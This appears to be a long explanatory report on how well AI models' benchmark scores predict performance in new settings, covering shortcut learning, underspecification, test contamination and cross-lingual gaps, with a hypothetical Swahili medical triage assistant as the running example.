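Camelyon17 is a dataset of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals, used to train and test models that detect tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95% at a hospital they had not seen. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Training on artificially varied images narrowed it considerably but did not remove it. Scores at the training hospitals would therefore have been almost no help in choosing between two of these models for the new hospital.

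One possible cause of the scatter is that many images come from the same slide and resemble each other, so the test contains fewer independent cases than images. Miller and colleagues produced a similar scatter on CIFAR-10 by building a test set from many altered copies of a few images.

A close linear fit between models' accuracy on old and new data can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method of searching for cases on which models with higher accuracy on the old data do worse.

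1. Train many models on the original data and record each one's accuracy on held-out cases from the same source.
2. Run every model on every case from the new source, and record whether each answer is right.
3. Decide how many new cases to select, and give each case an adjustable weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between old accuracy and accuracy on the selected cases as low as possible, with a penalty when the total weight differs from the chosen number.
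5. Measure the correlation on the selected cases again, using models that played no part in the selection.

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection. The correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images. On a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher original accuracy tended to do worse. Those models must have done well enough on the other 16,433 images to outweigh this. The largest subset with a clear reversal contained nearly half of the comments in a test of toxic-comment detection, but only 6% of the images in a test on sketches of objects.

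A search through 71,433 images for a subset that reverses a trend could succeed by luck, so the team ran several checks. The reversal appeared in the models held back for the final step and, less strongly, when the team selected images with some families of models and tested the result on others. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero among the images that models most often got wrong, so selecting difficult images doesn't explain the reversal. Rank correlations gave the same result, which rules out a few extreme models as the cause.

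These checks are good evidence that the reversal is real for those images and models of this kind, but weaker evidence for its cause. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the answer in the original data but not in the new setting. A difference in labelling could have the same effect. If the fifth collection's labels followed a different convention, a model that had learned the original convention well would disagree with them more often than a poor model would. The check on difficult images makes random labelling errors an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a consistent difference in convention.

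The practical use of the subset is also limited. The researchers held back some models for testing but no images, and a hospital can't easily tell which of its patients would belong to the subset. The label "Pleural Other", for less common conditions around the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images, a modest difference. The correlation of −0.60 could also go with only a small loss of accuracy, because a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The study still gives a strong reason not to infer from an overall trend that every group of patients benefits from a better model.

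### Models trained on broader data

Some models do better in a new setting than the line predicts, and the difference is called effective robustness. On the invented line above, a model with 90% accuracy on the old data should get 78% on the new data, so one that gets 84% has an effective robustness of six percentage points.

Miller and colleagues found examples among models trained on other, more varied data. ImageNet includes the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, so they could run ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 pictures without further training. These models fell on a separate line, with a smaller gap between their scores on the original test and a re-collected one. The gap was probably smaller because models trained on CIFAR-10 learn patterns particular to that dataset, and the ImageNet models were not trained on it. Part of the gap remained, which suggests that the re-collected pictures are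 also harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both sets.

Fine-tuning did not reliably preserve the advantage. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images, accuracy improved on both old and new data, but the models returned to the ordinary line. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped there, and would have helped less with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. A developer who fine-tunes a general model on English triage messages should therefore test it in the new setting both before and after fine-tuning, because its English score could rise even if it loses this advantage.

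Models that learn from both pictures and text may give more reason for optimism. Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on the images OODSelect had selected, without training them on the task. The correlations were positive on all five image datasets they list, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00, with 0.94 on the chest X-rays. They warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models were not trained specifically on the old data, so neither set represents the data they learned from, and since many of the datasets are public, the models may have already seen the test images.

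Developers train most current language models on so much material that few people outside the company can say which cases are new to the model. This breadth makes it more likely that the training data included something like the new setting, but it also makes a good score harder to interpret.

### Language models and agents

Much recent evidence concerns agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as web browsers. It mostly comes from comparing different benchmarks, so it involves larger changes than the image experiments. The usual measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

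*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) cites an analysis called Exgentic, in which rank correlations across six varied benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. With a correlation of 0.85, a buyer could use one benchmark to draw up a shortlist for another kind of task, but at 0.32 the shortlist would often leave out the best model.

Model rankings seem to carry over best between tests that require the same ability. *AgentVQA* (2026) presents a benchmark for agents that work with images and compares its ranking of models with those from three established tests. The rank correlations were 0.67 with a test of reasoning about images, 0.59 with one of hard science questions and 0.44 with one of reading charts. The benchmark's spatial planning section had a higher correlation, 0.895 across 12 models, with an interactive test of physical tasks. These samples are small, and the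 comparisons with the three established tests used only 150 to 250 questions from each, which adds noise.

Combining many tests into one number can hide such differences. The research group Epoch AI publishes an overall capabilities index, which Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A company choosing a programming assistant by the overall index alone would have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering.

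Rankings can also change between two tests of the same task. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, examined a contest for agents that manage industrial equipment. Teams saw their scores on public scenarios, and the organisers then ran their entries on hidden ones. For carrying out tasks, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13. That figure comes from only 13 entries, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives it a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. This is too wide to support the challenge paper's conclusion that public standing does not predict hidden performance. The planning track had 20 entries and a correlation of 0.69, but scores there still averaged 11.3 points lower on the hidden scenarios. The 20 teams also had only eight different public scores, so many were tied.

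In the planning result, as in the ImageNet one, scores fell but the models stayed in mostly the same order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern when using a subset of tasks to predict agents' full results on eight benchmarks. The order of the agents held up under every evaluation protocol tested, but predictions of their scores became much worse.

The Remote Labor Index shows how far scores on paid work can differ from scores on test questions. It consists of real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The table gives scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for this index, a hard academic exam and a test of operating a computer.

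| Test | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial set | 89.3% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 79.5% |

Fable 5.2 comes first and Opus 5.5 second on all three tests, but the size of the gap varies a lot. Fable 5.2 is only two points ahead at operating a computer, yet it matches the professional on nearly twice as many freelance projects. Fable 5.1 beats GPT-6 Astra by eight points on the exam but loses to it by three on the freelance projects, so no single conversion from exam scores to freelance results would fit all four models.

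Scores on the index have also risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 and 15.8% by July 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. Better models account for only part of this rise. For the July results, the evaluators gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise drafts. These scores measure a model together with its tools and budget, so a buyer who provides less of either should expect worse results.

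Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge. The team calibrated it on earlier models, whose combined score was 3.3%, and then applied it to two new ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human evaluators had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking was still good, with a correlation of 0.90. The judge would have been adequate for tracking which model was ahead, but not for deciding whether either was good enough to use for paid work.

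In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. They give several reasons why benchmark scores are higher than this. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train for them, and benchmark designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for an employee. These results apply to one research organisation, but other employers could copy the method.

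### Estimating accuracy without labels

All the measurements so far depend on knowing the right answers in the new setting. Two methods try to do without them.

The simpler one uses the model's confidence, which is the probability many models attach to each answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy. If the triage assistant averages 90% confidence on English messages and 86% on Swahili ones, its estimated accuracy in Swahili is 86%. This works only if the assistant is still calibrated in Swahili. If it misreads a common phrase and its confidence doesn't drop, its true accuracy might be 70% while the estimate stays at 86%.

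The other method, agreement on the line, compares models with each other. Researchers have found that when models' accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer often follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the clinics can do it in both languages. Suppose one pair of assistants agrees on 92% of English messages and 82% of Swahili ones, and another pair on 86% and 72%. After the probit transform, the first pair's agreement falls from 1.41 in English to 0.92 in Swahili, and the second's from 1.08 to 0.58. Both drop by about 0.5, so the line has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.5. An assistant with 90% accuracy in English should then get about 78% in Swahili. A real estimate would need many more pairs.

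Agreement is misleading when models make the same mistakes. Assistants that started from the same general model may misunderstand the same Swahili idiom, and their agreement would make the accuracy estimate too high. The method is also unjustified where accuracies don't follow a line, as with the tissue slides. Scattered agreement rates are a warning of this problem, but agreement rates that follow a line don't prove that the accuracies follow the same line.

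Neither method can detect concept shift. If every assistant confidently leaves the fever-only messages from malarial areas unflagged, confidence and agreement both stay high even though all those answers are wrong. Given the over-optimism that Rosenfeld and Garg describe, the clinics should use label-free estimates only to raise an alarm. A large fall in confidence or agreement would justify a closer look at the assistant, but the clinics would still need labels to approve a model, even if neither fell.

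### Ability profiles

A different approach is to describe both the tasks and the model in more detail than one score allows. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces scales for what a task demands, such as knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. The paper applies them to ADeLe, a collection of existing test questions. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on this work to measure what models tend to do as well as what they can do, ADeLe contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and each question has 18 ratings.

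To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group the questions by their level of demand and plot the model's success rate at each level. They fit an S-shaped curve to the points and define the ability as the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success, assuming the question's other demands are lower. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge.

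A profile like this can predict results for a new mix of tasks. Take a simple curve,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − demand))),

with an ability of 4.3 and an invented steepness k of 1.5. The model then has an 88% chance on a question at level 3 and a 26% chance at level 5. If half of a clinic's questions were at each level, and no other demand mattered, the expected accuracy would be 57%. This is reweighting by case type again, with one improvement: raters can place a new question on the scales even if nothing quite like it occurred in the benchmark, and they don't need the model's answer to do so.

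The prediction depends on whether the scales capture the demands that affect the model's performance. A profile from English tests would overestimate a model that can answer the medical questions in English but handles Swahili poorly, unless one of the scales captured the difference. Scales based on what is difficult for people can also fail to predict what is difficult for models. In some kinds of work, such as coding, agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index and did not find it. Agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time the professionals had taken. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

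## Checking whether the model relies on cues that will be missing

Training adjusts a model to make fewer mistakes on its training cases. Any cue that predicts the right answer in those cases helps, even if it is unrelated to the task. A shortcut is a cue that helps in training but fails where the model is used.

Suppose the triage developer collected its English messages through a web form that added "help needed today" to the top of a message whenever the patient ticked a box. In this invented example, the line appears in 80% of urgent messages and 10% of the others. A rule that looks only for this line would catch 160 of the 200 urgent messages in a set of 1,000 and wrongly flag 80 of the other 800. Its accuracy would be 88%, close to the assistant's 90%. The Swahili-speaking clinics receive ordinary text messages without the line, so the rule would flag none of them.

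Like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis records, the line is as common in the held-out messages as in the training messages, so an English test can't show how much the assistant depends on it.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of such a cue in 158,323 chest X-rays. The images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on images of other patients from those two places and on the Indiana images.

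| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone. It could gain on the combined set by recognising where an image came from. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but 20% of the other images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861. The team also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources.

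To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
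| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The networks with the best and worst scores at the training hospitals swapped ranks in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly 0.09 on each AUC, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. But the rise in scores at the training hospitals is well beyond what chance would explain, and it came only from changing how well the hospital predicted the disease.

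Removing this cue would have been difficult. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But cropping out the token would not have been enough, because most regions of an NIH image were sufficient on their own to identify where it came from.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects the condition on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many missed cases had no drain, then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without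 one. The overall figure of 0.87 hid the difference because 80% of the cases had drains. Patients without a drain need a diagnosis most, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

Testing at another hospital might not reveal this fault. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that exploits common medical practice may work well at new sites and still be of little clinical use. Doctors everywhere insert drains, so the cue would be present in any collection of past X-rays but missing when a new patient arrives in the emergency department. Test cases therefore have to come from the stage of care at which the model will be used.

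The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, since treated and untreated cases may differ in other ways. However, in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that first outlines the lungs and then looks for pneumothorax. It performed comparably with and without drains, so cases without drains are evidently not too hard for a model to detect.

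Shortcuts also limit what accuracy on the line can show. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo's argument that if a benchmark's new data contain the same helpful cues as the old data, models that use every cue do best on both, and the models' accuracies follow a line. Such a benchmark can't show how the models would do without those cues. Salaudeen and Koyejo advise developers to prefer benchmarks where the accuracies don't follow a line. This is a reasonable way to look for shortcuts, and OODSelect applies a similar idea to individual cases. But accuracies can also fail to follow a line because a test has too few independent cases.

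### Same score, different cues

In the pneumonia study, using the shortcut raised the score. In other cases, a model can score equally well with or without a shortcut, and which version the developer gets is a matter of chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out cases but behave differently on other data. The difference may come from an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, a number that determines details like a model's starting values.

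"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 95% of copies score between 15% and 24.5% on the pixelated pictures. The two sets of scores had no detectable correlation, so the ordinary scores did not help identify which copies would do better on pixelated pictures.

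A larger classifier pretrained on 300 million other images was more accurate on both tests. Its copies varied less than the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images (0.8 points) but more on low-contrast ones (1.9 points against 0.8), so more data had not solved the problem.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a model for diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the copies differed considerably in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Accuracy was almost unrelated to this reliance, so a developer could choose a copy that relies less on stereotypes without giving up accuracy.

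These models are small by current standards, and few organisations could afford to train dozens of copies of a leading language model. Still, any model that a developer retrains may have learned different cues even if its benchmark score is the same, so a clinic should test the exact version it will use.

### Memorised test questions

A language model can also score well by memorizing the test, which won't help it with a patient's new message. Benchmarks are often public, and the internet text that developers train on may include the questions and answers.

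The classic way to check whether a model has already seen the test questions is to search its training data for matching text. Researchers have also tested whether a model can complete a question from its first half, and have written new questions to see whether scores fall. In 2024, one team wrote GSM1k for such a comparison, in the same style as GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. GSM-Symbolic, another study from that period, made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers. It reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants, and suggested that the models could not really reason.

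*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main GSM-Symbolic experiment on 20 of those models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change when the analysis treated the 50 variants of each problem as related rather than independent. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. The study included no leading model and, with only 100 underlying problems, could have missed small drops. But it shows that a test for memorisation can easily measure something else, such as the effect of harder arithmetic.

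*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested four base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 80% of the GSM8K test and 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of the problems. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. It might have solved some of those items without having seen them, so 68.6 is a cautious minimum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so memorisation on this scale is not universal.

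*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats a comparison on 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could reflect overfitting to familiar tasks, but scores would also fall if the changes made the tasks harder. A clearer sign of exposure to the test is that Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included rules found only in the hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous version.

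Even slight exposure to a test during training may distort a model's score. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), including one copy of a test in the training data lowered small models' error on that test below what the researchers estimated they could reach with unlimited training on data without the test. Buyers can't usually inspect the training data, but they can try slot guessing, which means hiding one of the options in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models supplied the hidden option far less often for newly generated questions than for questions from existing benchmarks.

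A model may have learned from a test question even if it can't recite it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on reworded test questions, which filters that search for matching text didn't catch. New questions can have a similar problem if they follow a pattern that is very common in the training data. For the clinics, recent messages from their own patients are safer test questions than cases adapted from medical textbooks.

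### Wording, format and repeated tries

Models can also rely on the format or wording of a question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an earlier finding that small format changes shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 points. The best models no longer vary this much. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven types of change, at increasing strength, to the problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Stronger models largely coped with changes of format and wording, but did badly on questions with an impossible premise, which they should have declined to answer. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording a questionnaire barely changed the scores of eight current models (correlation 0.99). Those scores average many answers, so they could stay steady even if individual answers changed.

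A triage nurse has to act on individual answers, so it matters whether a model is consistently right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. The weakest model scored 19%.

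Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score therefore shows how much a single-try score can overstate reliability, but it doesn't prove that models rely on irrelevant details of a question. The researchers also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly, so these aren't typical easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, so a clinic that handles only written messages might see fewer failures.

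Another model's mistakes are a poor guide to where these failures will occur. *HumanVQA* (2026) found 518 picture questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. All eleven strong models tested answered the same 261 correctly, and only two were missed by nine or more models. Between one and eight models missed each of the rest, so the clinics need to test the assistant they intend to use.

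### Testing the triage assistant for shortcuts

The first step is to list candidate cues. The clinics and the developer can go through how the English messages reached the dataset and ask what will be different in Swahili: the form, the typical length, the time of day, English medical terms, or names that suggest a patient's age or sex. They should also ask whether anything in a message was added after a nurse or doctor reacted to it. This takes a few days' work and will miss any cue that nobody thinks of.

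The next step is a paired-change test, in which testers remove or swap one cue in each message and compare the assistant's answers to the two versions. In the invented example, 160 of the 200 urgent English messages contain the form's line, and the testers delete it from all 160.

| | Flagged without the line | Not flagged without it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with the line | 108 | 44 | 152 |
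| Not flagged with the line | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All | 112 | 48 | 160 |

Sensitivity on these messages falls from 95% to 70%, a drop of 25 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 8. Pairing makes the estimate more precise, because each message serves as its own comparison and only the 48 changed answers count. Suppose the assistant also catches 28 of the 40 urgent messages that never had the line (70%). Comparing those 40 with the other 160 would give the same 25-point gap, but with a margin of about 15 points, and the gap might simply mean that patients who ticked the box were more obviously ill. Deleting the line rules out that explanation, because the patients are the same in both conditions. At the clinics, where 50 in 1,000 messages are urgent, a sensitivity of 70% means 15 missed patients instead of 5, before the change of language has any effect.

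Several controls make the result easier to trust. The testers should run the unchanged messages twice, because some answers may vary even when the message doesn't. Deleting a line also shortens the message, so they should try replacing it with a neutral sentence of the same length. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing the effect of adding an irrelevant clause to a mathematics problem with that of adding a filler clause matched in length and digits. The testers should also include changes that ought to alter the answer, such as turning "no chest pain" into "chest pain", because an assistant that never changed its answer would pass all the other tests.

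If a change shouldn't affect the right answer, the testers can count changed flags without any labels, though a Swahili speaker must check that the edited Swahili messages still read naturally and mean the same. For rewording, *The Wording Effect* (2026) suggests reporting the worst and best accuracy across versions alongside the usual score. The main weakness of these tests is that checking cues one at a time can miss a model that switches to another cue when one disappears, as the pneumonia network could have done without the metal token.

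If the developer fine-tuned the assistant, it can repeat the fine-tuning with, say, ten random seeds and run the same tests on every copy. This takes about ten times as much computing, and the clinics can't do it themselves. If the copies' results differ widely, the English data don't determine how the assistant should behave without the cue. Similar results are less informative, because every copy may have learned the same shortcut. Repeating only the fine-tuning also misses differences that arise earlier. D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed for BERT's initial training mattered too.

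The last check is to search the assistant's errors for common features, as the radiologist did with the collapsed lungs. This needs labelled cases and an expert's time, and it can find cues that weren't on anybody's list. But the expert may overlook rare types of case or subtle patterns. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried automatic clustering, which groups cases that the model represents in similar ways. Someone still has to look at each group and work out what its cases share. For collapsed lungs, clustering produced a high-error group in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate the types of case on which the model did poorly from those on which it did well.

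A cue that nobody has thought of can escape all these checks if it is present in every test case. If every urgent English message had carried the form's line, every missed message would have carried it too, and the errors would not have revealed it. At Mount Sinai, emergency scans were stored with black and white reversed. A network had already learned to separate emergency from ward scans perfectly, but Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they looked at the images. The best protection is to test on Swahili messages exactly as they reach the clinics, before any nurse has responded. Cues that existed only in the English data will be missing from those messages, whether or not anyone knows about them. A poor result will show that the English score can't be relied on, though it won't identify the missing cue.

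## Measuring the language gap with test questions

The clinics' own Swahili messages are the best test material, but collecting and labelling them takes time. Published tests already exist in Swahili and dozens of other languages, and they can show whether the general model inside the triage assistant is worth trying. The usual measure is the cross-lingual gap, the difference between a model's score in English (or another source language) and its score on the same tasks in the target language. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reported that the gap was still large for many languages outside a small group of dominant ones. The best models have since almost closed the gap on the most popular translated test, but other kinds of test still show large differences.

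### Why models do worse in some languages

Models learn mostly from web text, which represents languages very unevenly. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have few despite hundreds of millions of speakers. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech for training and testing, so a model has seen fewer examples of its grammar and vocabulary, including the words people use for their symptoms.

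Models also process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers build the list from the character sequences most common in the training text, so a common English word gets its own token and a word in a rarer language often takes several. A list built mainly from English would cut the Swahili word "hawajalala" ("they have not slept yet") into fragments that may not match its meaningful parts. The same message then takes more computation to process in Swahili than in English. The effect on accuracy is harder to determine, because the languages that need the most tokens per word usually also have the least training text.

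A model may learn a fact in one language and fail to retrieve it in another. *ECLeKTic* tests for this with questions drawn from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of 12 languages. One asks, in German, which country AFN Bremerhaven was in. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 20 models, used this test without web search. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 68.5% of the time in the language of the original page and 60.5% in the others. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 55.5% and 45.2%. Facts carried over better between languages with the same script, but script made little difference to mathematics or academic questions. Bajpai and colleagues consider the problem of limited practical importance because search is easily available, but that reason applies less to an assistant that answers without search.

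Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly in English. When Bajpai and colleagues asked two Gemini models questions in other languages, 96% to 99% of the reasoning was in English. Reasoning in English about a Swahili message could lose some of the message's nuance. On exam questions, though, reasoning narrows the language gap. With reasoning turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.9 points lower in other languages than in English. With it on, the model scored 1.9 points higher in other languages than in English. Reasoning may help less on tasks that depend on exact wording or tone, which exam questions rarely test.

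### Scores on translated questions

Global-MMLU is a version of the MMLU knowledge test in 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives results for current Claude models as a percentage of each model's English score.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
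| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

This is a big change from a few years ago. In tests that OpenAI published alongside GPT-4o, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 80% of a set of easy science questions correctly in English, 62% in Swahili and 27% in Yoruba.

Reporting a score as a percentage of the English score can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose Haiku 5.5 gets 90% of the English questions right (an invented figure). It would then get 78% right in Yoruba, so its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 22%.

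The measured gap also depends on how the test is run. Anthropic ran the models at their maximum effort setting, which allows the most reasoning, and a clinic that chooses a cheaper setting may see a larger gap. On one of Bajpai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.4 points higher in other languages than in English with its default amount of reasoning, but 3.2 points lower with minimal reasoning. Anthropic also excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model left unanswered, which made up as much as 1.7% of the questions behind a score. Excluding that many could noticeably change Fable 5.2's shortfall in Yoruba, which is only 1.5%.

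Bad translations can look like a language gap. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) criticises Global-MMLU for mixing professional, volunteer and Google translations, which makes the quality vary between languages. Translation errors probably don't explain much of Haiku 5.5's 13% shortfall in Yoruba, because Fable 5.2 answered nearly as many questions correctly in Yoruba as in English. But a stronger model may be better at inferring what a garbled question meant, especially if it has memorised the English original, which has been public for years.

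For their own test, Xuan and colleagues put the same 11,829 questions into 29 languages, with up to ten answer options each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the questions, then criticised and revised its own work, and OpenAI models checked for serious discrepancies. In 15 of the languages, two professional translators rated a sample of 280 questions. Only the Yoruba law questions were rated poorly enough to need retranslating. In the 2025 results, some models scored above 75% in Western European languages and others as low as 0.6% in certain African ones. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so a score of 0.6% probably means the model rarely produced a usable answer.

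Bajpai and colleagues tested models from several developers on a shorter version of MMLU-ProX, using the same procedure for each. These models are older than the Claude models in the previous table.

| Model | Developer | English | Average of 28 other languages | Share of English score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 80.7% | 82.1% | 102% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 82.5% | 76.7% | 93% |
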